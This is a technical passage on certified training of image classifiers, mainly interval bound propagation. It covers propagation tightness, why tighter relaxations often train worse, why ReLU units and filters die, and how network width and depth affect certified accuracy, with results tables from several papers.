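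A variant of the sum-and-difference network from the first section has the weights

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product $W_2 W_1$ is $(0, -2)$, so the true output radius is 2ε. The product of the absolute values is $(2, 2)$, so the IBP radius is 4ε and the tightness is 0.5. Multiplying $W_1$ by ten increases the radii to 20ε and 40ε but leaves the tightness at 0.5, which can rise only if the pattern of the weights changes.

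If every entry in both matrices is 1, both products are $(2, 2)$ and the tightness is 1. But $W_1$ then has rank one, which means its rows are multiples of each other. Both hidden units compute the sum of the two inputs, and the network loses all information about their difference.

An exact bound doesn't always cost this much. The network in the example computes −2 times the second input, and other weights compute the same function with a tightness of 1:

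$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Any linear function with a single output has an exact version like this, in which every hidden unit computes a multiple of that function. This becomes difficult when several outputs share hidden units.

In a two-layer linear network, each hidden unit $k$ provides a path from input $j$ to output $i$ with strength $W_{2,ik} W_{1,kj}$. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact at every input if and only if, for each pair $(i, j)$, all the nonzero path strengths have the same sign.

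This condition is strict if no weight is zero. For any two inputs and two outputs, four signs describe how each output responds to each input. The product of the four must be positive, so any three determine the fourth. A network that computes both the sum and the difference of two inputs needs three positive signs and one negative, so IBP cannot be exact for it. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs could be chosen freely. More layers add more paths, all of which have to agree in sign.

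Zero weights make the condition easier to meet. For example, if one hidden unit copies the first input and another copies the second, the last layer can compute both their sum and their difference with exact bounds. IBP therefore favours sparse connections as well as matching signs. Switching off a unit in a ReLU network has a similar effect, because it removes every path through that unit.

Training on IBP bounds pushes networks in this direction. In a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units and random weights, the expected tightness is only about 0.056, whatever the variance of the weights. Mao and colleagues prove that the part of the IBP gradient that comes from the perturbation pushes towards greater tightness. The proof assumes that all outputs are equally tight and that the IBP widths change much more with the weights than the true widths do.

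For ReLU networks, they measure tightness around each image by removing the units that are off and treating the rest as a linear network. This is exact only for very small perturbations, because larger ones can switch units on or off. On a small MNIST network, the estimate differed from the true value by less than 0.5 percent up to a perturbation radius of 0.05 and by 2.2 percent at 0.1.

On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, IBP training produced a tightness of 0.803 at radius 2/255 and 0.977 at 8/255, compared with 0.001 and 0.007 for adversarial training with PGD. The IBP networks also had much lower natural accuracy, 63.0 percent against 81.2 at the smaller radius. At that radius, methods with intermediate tightness certified more images than IBP did. A rising weight norm like the one in the CROWN-IBP experiment is compatible with these results, because it shows only that training did not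 hold down the overall scale of the weights, not which combinations of signs the bound still allows.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse

IBP often gives the best results, though it should give the worst if looser bounds meant heavier penalties. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five bounds on several datasets, using the same bound for training and certification. Among them, DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation. hBox treats affine layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. CROWN-IBP (R) uses the CROWN-IBP bound throughout training instead of moving to pure IBP.

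| Bound | Tightness score | Continuous in the weights | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

The tightness score, which differs from propagation tightness, is the area under the curve of how many images a bound certifies at each radius, measured on one MNIST network with ordinary training. It therefore ranks the bounds by how well they verify a fixed network, and this ranking is nearly the reverse of the ranking by how well they work for training.

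Jovanović and colleagues mention over-regularisation as a conjecture that earlier work had not investigated further. They suspect the optimisation instead, and a theorem supports them. If one bound is strictly tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies on the same network. A perfect search for the network with the highest certified accuracy would therefore do at least as well with the tighter bound. Of the bounds in the table, only hBox is provably tighter than IBP in every case. However, on a five-layer dense MNIST network, hBox certified 57.0 percent of the digits and IBP certified 74.0 percent.

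The theorem doesn't quite rule out over-regularisation, since training minimises a loss rather than the number of failed proofs. In the previous section's linear example, the bound was exact and training still set a useful weight to zero. But the hBox interval is never wider than the IBP interval, so its certified loss on a given network is never higher, and a heavier penalty probably doesn't explain the 17-point gap between the two. DeepZ's interval can be wider or narrower than IBP's, so the conjecture could still hold for Wong and Kolter's relaxation.

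Jovanović and colleagues propose that some bounds mislead gradient descent because they jump when a weight changes slightly. One example is a one-unit network with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w) + 1$, where the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $w$ is the only weight. For $w$ between −1 and 1, the unit is unstable and the true minimum output is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either zero or its own input, whichever leaves less area between the bounding lines. At $w = 0$ it uses zero and gets the correct lower bound of 1. At $w = 0.01$ it uses the input and gets 0.01. The gradient there does not reflect that lowering $w$ by 0.01 would raise the bound by 0.99. IBP gives 1 in both cases.

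DeepZ's bounds have no jumps, but they can be very sensitive to the weights. Jovanović and colleagues move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and study the output bound as a function of δ. For IBP, this function is piecewise linear. For DeepZ and CROWN, it is a ratio of polynomials, and their formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on its degree in a network with three weight layers of 100 units each. Actual losses may be much simpler. But the limit applies to the same relaxation with which the weight norm stalled in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so a loss surface with many poor local optima could also explain the high error there.

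Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately made IBP worse by widening the interval before every ReLU by an amount that jumps as the interval moves. They varied how often it jumps while keeping the average looseness roughly equal. With few jumps, the network certified 81.8 percent of MNIST digits on average over four runs. With three hundred times as many jumps it certified 79.0 percent, and with a thousand times as many 57.0 percent, with large differences between runs. When the widening was small enough, even the most frequent jumps did no harm.

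With the widening doubled, training with the most frequent jumps always ended at 11.3 percent accuracy. This is about the share of ones among the MNIST test images, so the network had probably collapsed to a constant answer, as it would under a large enough penalty. Such a collapse is therefore not, by itself, evidence of over-regularisation.

The experiment shows that jumps can ruin training, but not that they explain the differences in the table. In ordinary relaxations, continuity, sensitivity and tightness are hard to separate. Jovanović and colleagues built several variants of existing relaxations to improve one property at a time, and found that the change often worsened another. None of the variants beat IBP. Their conclusions held when they changed the initialisation, optimiser, learning rate or explicit regularisation.

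Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, also blame the optimisation, but describe the problem as a lack of smoothness. They look at how much the loss varies along the training path. With IBP, the loss starts higher than with the tighter bounds but varies less and ends lower. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes the loss has no jumps, so it can't cover hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP (R). The theory can still apply to DeepZ.

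### Unstable units and the perturbation radius

Unstable units may be the common cause behind these accounts. They produce all the slack in a linear relaxation, the slopes that make DeepZ sensitive, and the choice of line that makes CROWN's bounds jump. Their number grows with the radius, which should increase both the penalty and the roughness of the loss.

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) studies the number of unstable units directly. It compares adversarial training with certified training, measuring robustness by a strong set of attacks rather than by proofs. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers fixed the size of the perturbation and restricted it to a limited number of random directions. When they allowed more directions, it became more likely that one of them led towards another class.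 The number of unstable units during training then rose, and certified training fell further behind adversarial training, by up to 15 percentage points in natural error and 5 in error under attack.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues also moved the classes closer together in synthetic data made of two concentric spheres, and again found more unstable units and a larger gap. All of these results are correlational, because, as they acknowledge, they cannot change the number of unstable units while holding everything else fixed. Their proposed mechanism is itself a form of over-regularisation. If the bound covers much more than the true perturbations can reach, it may extend across the correct boundary between two classes, and training then has to protect against changes that no attacker could make.

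They also found that the paradox depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Wong and colleagues' relaxation did better than every interval-based method they tried, including two versions of IBP. It also did best when they limited perturbations by Euclidean length, but it loses its advantage at large l-infinity radii. Any explanation of why tighter bounds train worse therefore has to account for why this happens mainly at large radii.

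### What happens when the loss is smoothed

If a rough loss is the problem, smoothing it should let tight bounds outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by averaging the certified loss over small random changes to the weights. They prove that the averaged loss has no jumps and has less sharp local optima. One of their two methods, PGPE, estimates a direction of improvement from the loss at 256 randomly changed copies of the network. The other, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two such copies, which is up to forty times faster but doesn't remove the effect of jumps as reliably.

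They used CROWN under its other name, DeepPoly, and checked every network with the same strong verifier. This removes a weakness of the earlier comparison, where each bound had certified its own networks. On a small three-layer network, the certified accuracies were:

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | CROWN, smoothed with PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
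| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

Smoothing put CROWN ahead of IBP at both small radii. It closed about 70% of the gap on MNIST at 0.3, but none of it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The result at 8/255 may understate the benefit, because PGPE is a weak optimiser that explores only 128 directions at a time. IBP, whose loss was already smooth, dropped four points when trained with PGPE at that radius, while CROWN dropped less than one. But the PGPE runs started from an adversarially trained network and the ordinary runs did not, so smoothing isn't the only difference between them.

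A larger, five-layer network gave a clearer result at 2/255. IBP certified 45.36 percent of CIFAR-10 images, CROWN with ordinary gradients 53.16 percent, and CROWN with RGS 54.91 percent. Most of the improvement came from the tighter bound, not from smoothing. This comparison changes the bound but keeps the network, data and verifier fixed, so it is close to the first section's test for over-regularisation, and IBP again appears over-regularised at this radius. The tighter bound also changes the loss surface, but it is usually thought to make that surface worse, which would reduce the measured improvement rather than cause it.

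At 8/255 the order reversed, and the five-layer network certified 29.12 percent with IBP and 25.25 percent with CROWN and RGS. Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks at large radii need stronger regularisation than CROWN provides, because a large radius makes many units unstable and proofs much harder to find. Zhang and colleagues conjectured the opposite. Balauca and colleagues add that more l1 regularisation would not be enough, since earlier work had already tuned that penalty for a related method. They think IBP does more than limit the size of the weights, which fits the results on propagation tightness.

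The accuracies under attack cast some doubt on this account. The CROWN network withstood attack on 25.93 percent of the images, less than one point above its certified accuracy, while the IBP network withstood attack on 29.14 percent. If the CROWN network were robust but hard to verify, the gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy would be much larger. The two networks therefore differed mostly in how robust they were, rather than in how hard they were to verify. The CROWN network's natural accuracy was also about one point lower. Too much regularisation or a failure to optimise the loss could produce this pattern.

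Balauca and colleagues also took a finished IBP network and continued training it with CROWN and RGS. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 29.12 to 29.25 percent and natural accuracy from 41.05 to 41.66 percent. On MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 87.71 to 88.69 percent, whereas training with CROWN and RGS from the usual start had reached only 87.04 percent. The same loss thus produced a better network from a better starting point, which suggests that ordinary training had failed to reach a good solution rather than that the bound's penalty had ruled it out. Their comparison includes no IBP network given the same extra training, so longer training may account for part of these gains, and the CIFAR-10 gain is small enough to be chance.

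## Why do ReLU units and filters die?

Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) can tighten the bounds by switching ReLU units off, even while other weights in the network grow. When a unit is unstable on an input, lowering its bias never worsens the certified margins for that input and often improves them. Training therefore tends to lower the bias until the unit outputs zero, and a unit that is off for every perturbed input gets no gradient that could turn it back on. Units can also die in training that doesn't use bounds, if the data include examples that the network can't fit.

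### How the bound pushes a unit towards zero

Suppose a unit's value before the ReLU lies between $c - r$ and $c + r$, so that $c$ is the centre of the interval and $r$ is half its width. The output interval then depends on the state of the unit:

| State | Condition | Output interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | $c \ge r$ | $c-r$ to $c+r$ | $2r$ |
| Unstable | $-r < c < r$ | 0 to $c+r$ | $c+r$ |
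| Inactive | $c \le -r$ | 0 to 0 | 0 |

The bias changes $c$ but not $r$, so a small change in the bias affects the width only in the unstable state. With $c = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, the output ranges from 0 to 0.7. Lowering the bias by 0.8 moves the centre to −0.6 and the upper end before the ReLU to −0.1, so the output is exactly zero and has no width. Halving the unit's weights and bias instead would only reduce the width to 0.35.

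While the unit is unstable, the lower end of its output interval stays at zero and only the upper end moves with the bias. Raising the bias therefore widens the interval, and the intervals IBP computes for later layers then contain the old ones, so no certified margin can rise. Lowering the bias narrows the interval, so no certified margin can fall and the certified loss on this input can't increase.

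This holds even for a unit that is useful for classification. Suppose the unit is in the last hidden layer and its output is added to the margin between the true class and a rival. IBP uses the lowest possible output, which is zero, so the unit adds nothing to the certified margin and a slightly higher bias would not help. If the output is subtracted from the margin instead, IBP uses the highest output, 0.7, and lowering the bias by 0.1 raises the certified margin by 0.1. The gradient on this input therefore either leaves the bias unchanged or lowers it, even though in the first case raising the bias by more than 0.3 would make the unit's lowest output positive and increase the certified margin.

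Only inputs for which the unit is already active can push its bias up. A larger perturbation radius increases $r$, so fewer inputs satisfy $c \ge r$ and the unit is unstable for more of them. This shifts the balance towards lower biases.

The incoming weights change in a similar way. In the hidden layers, a unit's inputs come from earlier ReLUs, so they are never negative. IBP computes the upper end of the unit's interval by multiplying positive weights by the upper ends of these inputs and negative weights by the lower ends. Lowering any weight therefore lowers the upper end or leaves it unchanged. Positive weights shrink, but negative ones can grow in absolute value, so a unit can switch off while the norm of its weights increases.

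Shi and colleagues give a more general explanation. IBP is exact for an inactive unit, but for an active one it ignores how the output depends on the input, so training that tightens the bounds favours inactive units. A linear relaxation is exact in both states, so it should favour inactive units less. In the example, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by its input, because $c$ is positive. This lower bound on the output is −0.3 and rises with the bias, so a unit that supports the true class now has a gradient towards becoming active. An activation that is also flat at the top, such as a ramp, would have a second state in which the bounds have zero width.

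### Why units rarely recover

Once a unit is inactive for an input, small changes to its incoming weights or bias leave both bounds on its output at zero, so that input contributes nothing to the gradient of those weights or the bias. It also contributes nothing to the gradient of the outgoing weights, because these multiply an output of zero.

Changes outside a unit can revive it even if it is off for every training input. Earlier layers may change the values that reach it, and the random crops and flips that Shi and colleagues apply to CIFAR-10 images may produce an input that switches it on. The rising radius during warm-up can also make it unstable again. With $c = -0.6$ and $r = 0.5$ the unit is inactive, but if $r$ grows to 0.7, the upper end is 0.1 and the unit gets a gradient again. On such an input, however, the gradient can only lower the bias or leave it unchanged, so the unit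 is likely to switch off again.

A convolutional filter applies the same weights and bias at every position in an image. On a 32 by 32 image it can act as 1,024 ReLU units, each with its own interval centre and half-width. The gradient for the bias is summed over all positions and images. Suppose a filter is active at 20 positions, where it detects something useful, and unstable at 300 others. Up to 300 positions then push the bias down, which also weakens the output at the 20 useful ones. If the interval at a useful position reaches down to zero, that position becomes unstable too and stops pushing the bias up.

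Weight sharing also protects a filter to some extent, because one active position in one image is enough to give it a gradient that can raise the bias. The filter dies only if it is off at every position in every image. When that happens, the network loses a whole channel, including all the weights that connect it to the next layer.

### What the measurements show

Shi and colleagues measured the states of the ReLU units in CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, after 160 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. They tested the two steps of batch normalisation, centring and scaling, separately. The unstable share below is the remainder after the active and inactive shares:

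| Batch normalisation | Active | Unstable | Inactive | Images without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 2.1% | 90.6% | 69.9% |
| Centring only | 13.5% | 1.8% | 84.7% | 68.1% |
| Scaling only | 16.9% | 2.7% | 80.4% | 67.8% |
| Both | 21.3% | 2.8% | 75.9% | 65.6% |

Without normalisation, the network had about twelve inactive units for every active one on a typical image. Full batch normalisation nearly tripled the active share. Centring moves the intervals towards zero before the learned shift. For scaling, Shi and colleagues only conjecture that easier optimisation makes the network less likely to reduce its loss by switching most units off.

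These networks were probably trained with a modified version of IBP. The errors in the last row match those of Shi and colleagues' full method, which also changes the initialisation and adds a regulariser that balances active and inactive units. If all four rows include these changes, plain IBP may produce an even larger imbalance. Certified accuracy rises with the share of active units, but this does not show that inactive units cause the errors, because batch normalisation also helps ordinary training.

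Shi and colleagues' curves for CNN-7 trained with plain IBP show a larger imbalance after a shorter warm-up. They note that almost all units are unstable at the start of training and that most gradually become active or inactive. A slow increase in the radius may give useful units time to become firmly active for some images, which then keep the bias up. With a fast increase, the units are unstable for more images, and these push the bias down. The curves are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

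In Shi and colleagues' experiments, CROWN-IBP, which relies partly on a linear relaxation, had about 19 percent active units. This fits the single-unit calculation. They also say this is more than their improved IBP training produced, which is hard to reconcile with the 21.3 percent in the table unless the two comparisons used different settings.

Wong and Kolter plotted randomly chosen filters from a network they trained on MNIST digits with their linear relaxation at radius 0.1. The network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 channels, followed by a layer of 100 units. Most of the plotted weights in both convolutional layers were near zero, and some filters were entirely zero. Wong and Kolter attribute this to the l1 term in their bound. They did not count the zero filters or plot filters from an ordinary network for comparison, so the plots don't show how common such filters are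 or how much of the sparsity comes from the bound.

Unlike a dead filter, a filter with zero weights can have a nonzero output, but that output is the same at every position in every image. It equals the bias if the bias is positive and zero otherwise. The output therefore carries no information about the image, and its interval has zero width. Training can thus remove a filter's contribution to the bound by lowering its bias or by shrinking its weights to zero.

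Wong and Kolter also recorded the units' states on the training images. On average, more than half of the units in the first layer and about 90 percent in the third were inactive, but in the second layer more were active than inactive. Very few were unstable in any layer. The second layer is evidence against the claim that certified training switches off most units in every layer, although that claim is more plausible for IBP than for a linear relaxation.

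### Inactive for one input or dead for all

Both sets of measurements count units that are inactive for a given input, which can be a poor guide to how many are dead. In Wong and Kolter's third layer, about 90 of the 100 units were inactive for a typical digit. That average is consistent with no dead units, if each of the ten digits used its own ten units, or with 90 dead units, if the same 90 were off for every digit. Likewise, the 90.6 percent in Shi and colleagues' unnormalised network is an upper limit on the share of units that are inactive for every image, and the true share could be much smaller.

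*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2020) distinguishes dead units from dead inputs. An input is dead at a layer if it produces no gradient for that layer's weights, which normally means every unit in the layer is off for it. If all the units in one layer die, the whole network becomes untrainable, because its output no longer depends on its input.

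They also prove that a unit with random weights is off for any given input with probability one half, as long as each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. About half the units in an untrained network are therefore off for each image, even if none is dead. To find dead units, researchers would have to check each unit on the whole dataset, and each filter at every position in every image. A filter with zero weights is easier to identify, because its weights are enough to establish that its output doesn't depend on the image.

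### Examples that the network can't fit

Units can also die in ordinary training if the labels are wrong. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) prove that a small enough gradient step on a misclassified example lowers the norm of every layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The proof covers classification into two classes with activations such as ReLU, and treats any biases as part of the weight matrices.

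The calculation is simplest for the last layer. Let $v$ be its weights, $a$ its inputs and $y = \pm 1$ the label, so that the margin is $m = y\, v \cdot a$. A gradient step of size $h$ adds $h \ell y a$ to the weights, where $\ell > 0$ measures how steeply the loss falls as the margin rises. The squared norm becomes

$$\|v\|^2 + 2h\ell m + h^2 \ell^2 \|a\|^2 .$$

When an example is misclassified, $m$ is negative, so the middle term lowers the norm. For small $h$, the middle term outweighs the last term. The norms of the earlier layers also shrink because, under very small gradient steps, the squared norms of all layers change at the same rate.

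Cornacchia and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on random labels, drawing a new label each time an example was used. Without biases, the weights decayed to almost zero. The units could not die because the inputs were symmetric about zero, so a unit that was off for one input was on for its negative. With biases, the weights did not vanish, but the biases drifted downwards until the units responded to almost no inputs. The weights had shrunk early in training, which made it easier for the negative biases to dominate.

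Whether units die also depends on the learning rate. In a simplified model without biases, where each input activates a different set of weights, a large learning rate provably switches off every hidden unit, while a small one leaves at least about half of the units responding to each input. Once a unit in this model stops responding to an input, it never responds to that input again. In experiments on MNIST images with random labels, all the units died at a learning rate of 0.001.

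In certified training, an image that the network can't certify at the current radius affects the weight norms almost exactly as a misclassified example does in standard training. Without biases, the certified margin $M$ scales with each layer's weights, so a small gradient step on the certified loss changes the squared norm of each layer by about $2h\ell M$. An image with a negative certified margin therefore lowers the norms, even if the network classifies the unperturbed image correctly. With more than two classes, the sign of the change depends on an average of the margins that counts the lowest ones most.

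The analogy with label noise is weaker for unit death. Random labels contain no information, so a network can do no better than give a constant answer. But an image without a certificate keeps its correct label, so the network can still learn from it, particularly if other images of the same class are easier to certify. Unlike label noise, interval bounds also directly push the biases down on unstable inputs. At a large radius both effects probably act at once, and counting dead units would not separate them.

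Wong and Kolter's digit network suggests that a high share of units can be inactive even without unfitted examples. The network certified all but 5.82 percent of the test digits, yet 90 percent of its third layer was inactive. Unfitted examples may still have switched some units off early in training, when the network could certify fewer digits.

A network with one hidden layer of 500 units, which Wong and Kolter trained to recognise human activities from smartphone data, comes closer to the random-label case. At radius 0.5, its error was 47.08 percent on unperturbed inputs, and the bound on its error under perturbation was 67.86 percent. At radius 1, both were 81.80 percent. Perturbations could no longer increase the error, so the network was probably giving the same answer for every input, but they don't report whether its units had died or its weights had vanished.

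Milder label noise also switches units off, but it can improve accuracy. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with 240 hidden units to distinguish points on the surface of a 60-dimensional cube from points on a slightly smaller cube. Changing each label to a random one with probability 0.2 reduced the average number of active units from about 94 to 47 and test error from 49 to 21 percent. On MNIST, randomising labels with probability 0.1 reduced the share of active units from 25 to 6 percent and also lowered test error.

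Ordinary training on correct MNIST labels had already left 75 percent of those units off for a typical digit. That is close to the 75.9 percent inactive in Shi and colleagues' normalised CIFAR-10 network, although the datasets and architectures differ. A high share of inactive units is therefore neither unique to certified training nor necessarily harmful.

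## How much capacity goes unused, and do larger networks help?

Certified training leaves most of a network's units inactive for any one image, but the number of inactive units is a poor measure of wasted capacity, because some training methods use fewer units than interval bound propagation (IBP) and are more accurate. Larger networks usually do a little better at small perturbation radii, but the improvement is less reliable at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, weakening the bound raises certified accuracy far more than adding units does.

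### How many units one image switches on

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues measured model utilisation in CNN-7, a network with more than ten million weights. Utilisation is the share of ReLU units that are active on unperturbed images. After ordinary training on MNIST digits, with no training for robustness, it was 42.99 percent, so a certified network's utilisation should be compared with a baseline of 43 percent, not 100.

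They wanted to know whether newer methods beat IBP by keeping more units in use. Two of these methods are TAPS, which uses intervals for the early layers and an attack for the rest, and MTL-IBP, which mixes the loss under attack with the IBP loss. Both constrain the network less than IBP does, so one would expect more active units. At radius 0.1, however, both switched off more units than IBP. At radius 0.3, they kept more units in use, while IBP struggled to activate more. The accuracies below are averages over three runs:

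| Method | Natural, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Natural, ε = 0.3 | Certified, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.86% | 98.25% | 98.55% | 93.82% |
| TAPS | 99.20% | 98.50% | 98.58% | 93.90% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.16% | 98.31% | 98.75% | 93.82% |

Low utilisation is not harmful in itself. At radius 0.1, TAPS used fewer units than IBP but had higher certified and natural accuracy, and both gains were several times the variation between runs. MTL-IBP also had clearly higher natural accuracy, but its lead in certified accuracy was only about as large as that variation.

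Mao and colleagues suggest that a good method uses few units when the task is easy and more when it is hard. The results at 0.3 support this only weakly. TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more units in use there but certified no more digits than IBP, allowing for variation between runs. MTL-IBP gained 0.2 points of natural accuracy and TAPS almost nothing.

The training settings also differed. At radius 0.1, MTL-IBP's explicit penalty on the absolute values of the weights was five times IBP's, which may have switched off some of MTL-IBP's units. The penalty can't explain the result for TAPS, which used half of IBP's. But both newer methods gave the loss on unperturbed digits a weight of 30 percent, while IBP trained only on the certified loss. All the networks tested at 0.1 had trained at 0.2, so the two sets of networks differ less in training radius than in the radius they are labelled with.

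The same pattern appeared in EDAC, a form of adversarial training designed to make robustness generalise better to new images. EDAC computes no bounds, so bounds can't be the only reason a network uses fewer units at a small radius. Mao and colleagues add that EDAC resists attack better than standard adversarial training with PGD. On MNIST this holds only at radius 0.3, where EDAC reached 95.02 percent adversarial accuracy and PGD 93.83. At 0.1 they were nearly equal, at 98.95 and 98.97 percent.

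On CIFAR-10, utilisation after ordinary training was 35.79 percent. Across datasets, Mao and colleagues found that certified training sometimes used more units than adversarial training and sometimes fewer.

Shi and colleagues' counts from the previous section give a rough estimate of utilisation under certified training at 8/255. With full batch normalisation, 21.3 percent of units were active over the whole perturbation region, and so on for the unperturbed image, while 75.9 percent were inactive over the whole region, and so off. The remaining 2.8 percent could be either, so utilisation was between 21.3 and 24.1 percent. That is about two thirds of the level after ordinary training, although the two experiments used different training settings.

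Neither number measures how much capacity is unused, because different images can use different units. A more direct test is to change the network's size and see whether its accuracy changes.

### Larger networks under a linear relaxation

Wong and colleagues wrote in 2018 that robust training typically over-regularises even large networks until many filters and weights are exactly zero. In the same work, they trained networks of three sizes with their linear relaxation.

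The small network has two convolutional layers and one dense layer of 100 units. The large one has four convolutional layers and two dense layers of 512 units. The third is a residual network (ResNet), in which skip connections carry values past some of the layers. For CIFAR-10 they have 6,244, 62,464 and 107,496 hidden units respectively. The table gives the certified error, with the natural error in brackets:

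| Data and radius | Small | Large | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.99% (1.37%) | 3.67% (1.08%) | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 43.10% (14.87%) | 45.66% (12.61%) | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.75% (38.91%) | 46.59% (31.28%) | 46.11% (31.72%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.25% (72.24%) | 83.43% (80.56%) | 78.22% (71.33%) |

The large network does better than the small one at both small radii and worse at both large ones. This would be expected from over-regularisation if the penalty grows with the radius and the number of layers. On MNIST at 0.3, the large network makes fewer errors on unperturbed digits, so it uses some of its extra units, but it is harder to certify or less robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by contrast, its error on unperturbed images is more than eight points higher than the small network's. Either an excessive penalty or a failure to optimise the training loss could cause this.

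The ResNet is even larger than the large network, yet it has the lowest certified error at 8/255, so size alone can't explain why the large network did so badly there. Skip connections may have made the ResNet easier to train. But its certified error is only about one percentage point lower than the small network's, and it has 17 times as many units and takes 35 times as long to train per pass over the data.

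The large network is both wider and deeper than the small one, so these results can't separate the effects of width and depth. They also come from a linear relaxation, and IBP might behave differently for the reasons given in the previous sections.

Gowal and colleagues made an early attempt to train a much larger network with IBP. They used a WideResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer, on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At radius 1/255, its certified error was 93.87 percent. Certifying about 6 percent of the images is far better than guessing among a thousand classes, but a large architecture clearly wasn't enough for high certified accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, IBP later certified 19.82 percent at the same radius with CNN-7 on TinyImageNet, whose images are the same size. Much of that difference may come from the easier task, since TinyImageNet has only 200 classes.

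### Width and depth under interval bounds

Mao and colleagues varied width and depth separately in their study of IBP. They trained CNN-7 at its normal width and at two or four times that width, using both IBP and SABR, which applies IBP only to a small box around a point found by an attack. The table shows certified accuracy before and after widening:

| Data and radius | Width | IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|
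| MNIST, 0.1 | × 4 | 98.10% → 98.23% | 98.20% → 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | × 4 | 93.26% → 93.35% | 93.38% → 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | × 2 | 55.85% → 56.18% | 62.84% → 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | × 2 | 34.17% → 33.98% | 34.12% → 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | × 2 | 19.46% → 19.92% | 21.21% → 21.36% |

On MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two methods gain about equally from the extra width. At the larger radii, SABR gains 0.47 and 0.83 points, while IBP gains 0.09 and loses 0.19. This fits the explanation that IBP's penalty prevents a network from using its extra units, because width should then help more under SABR's weaker penalty.

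But the differences are small. Across three runs of the *CTBENCH* networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 points for IBP and 0.62 for SABR, so the contrast at that radius may be chance. On MNIST at 0.3, the deviations were 0.10 and 0.06 points, which makes the contrast there more credible. The wider SABR network also lost 0.34 points of natural accuracy.

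Mao and colleagues argue that these gains, though small, are similar in size to those from several years of new training methods. Better tuning can improve results as much without extra width. In *CTBENCH*, IBP at normal width certified 93.80 percent on MNIST at 0.3 and 35.28 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than the wider IBP networks above. At 2/255, the results were almost the same, 55.99 percent with tuning and 56.18 percent with doubled width.

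Width helps far more when the network is small. Mao and colleagues also used IBP to train a dense network with six hidden layers on MNIST at radius 0.1. Certified accuracy was 67.71 percent with 100 units per layer, 73.77 percent with 200, and 79.89 percent with 400. Natural accuracy rose from 85.70 to 90.31 percent. Capacity clearly limited this network, whereas CNN-7 already reaches about 98 percent certified accuracy at the same radius and has little room to improve.

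Width has a benefit besides letting a network fit more complicated functions. Suppose one linear layer compresses an input with $d$ coordinates into $k$ numbers, and the next layer reconstructs the input from them. If the data lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction can be perfect for every data point. But an attacker can change each coordinate separately and so move the input out of the subspace, where the reconstruction is no longer exact.

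Mao and colleagues prove that, for a random subspace with $k$ much smaller than $d$, the interval radius grows on average as follows:

$$\text{IBP: } \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon} \approx 0.64\,k, \qquad \text{optimal intervals: } \frac{\delta^*}{\varepsilon} \approx 0.80\sqrt{k}.$$

With $k = 100$, IBP makes the input interval about 64 times as wide, and even the best possible interval is about 8 times as wide as the original. If $k = d$, the two layers can copy each coordinate and the interval doesn't grow. A narrow layer can therefore make the bound much looser without losing any information about the data. A wide layer has room to keep signals separate, which also makes it easier to avoid the conflicting signs that loosen IBP.

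Width loosens the bounds at the start of training, but depth loosens them much more. Quadrupling the width of a random two-layer linear network only halves its propagation tightness. With more layers, the tightness is at most

$$\tau(d_{\min})^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor},$$

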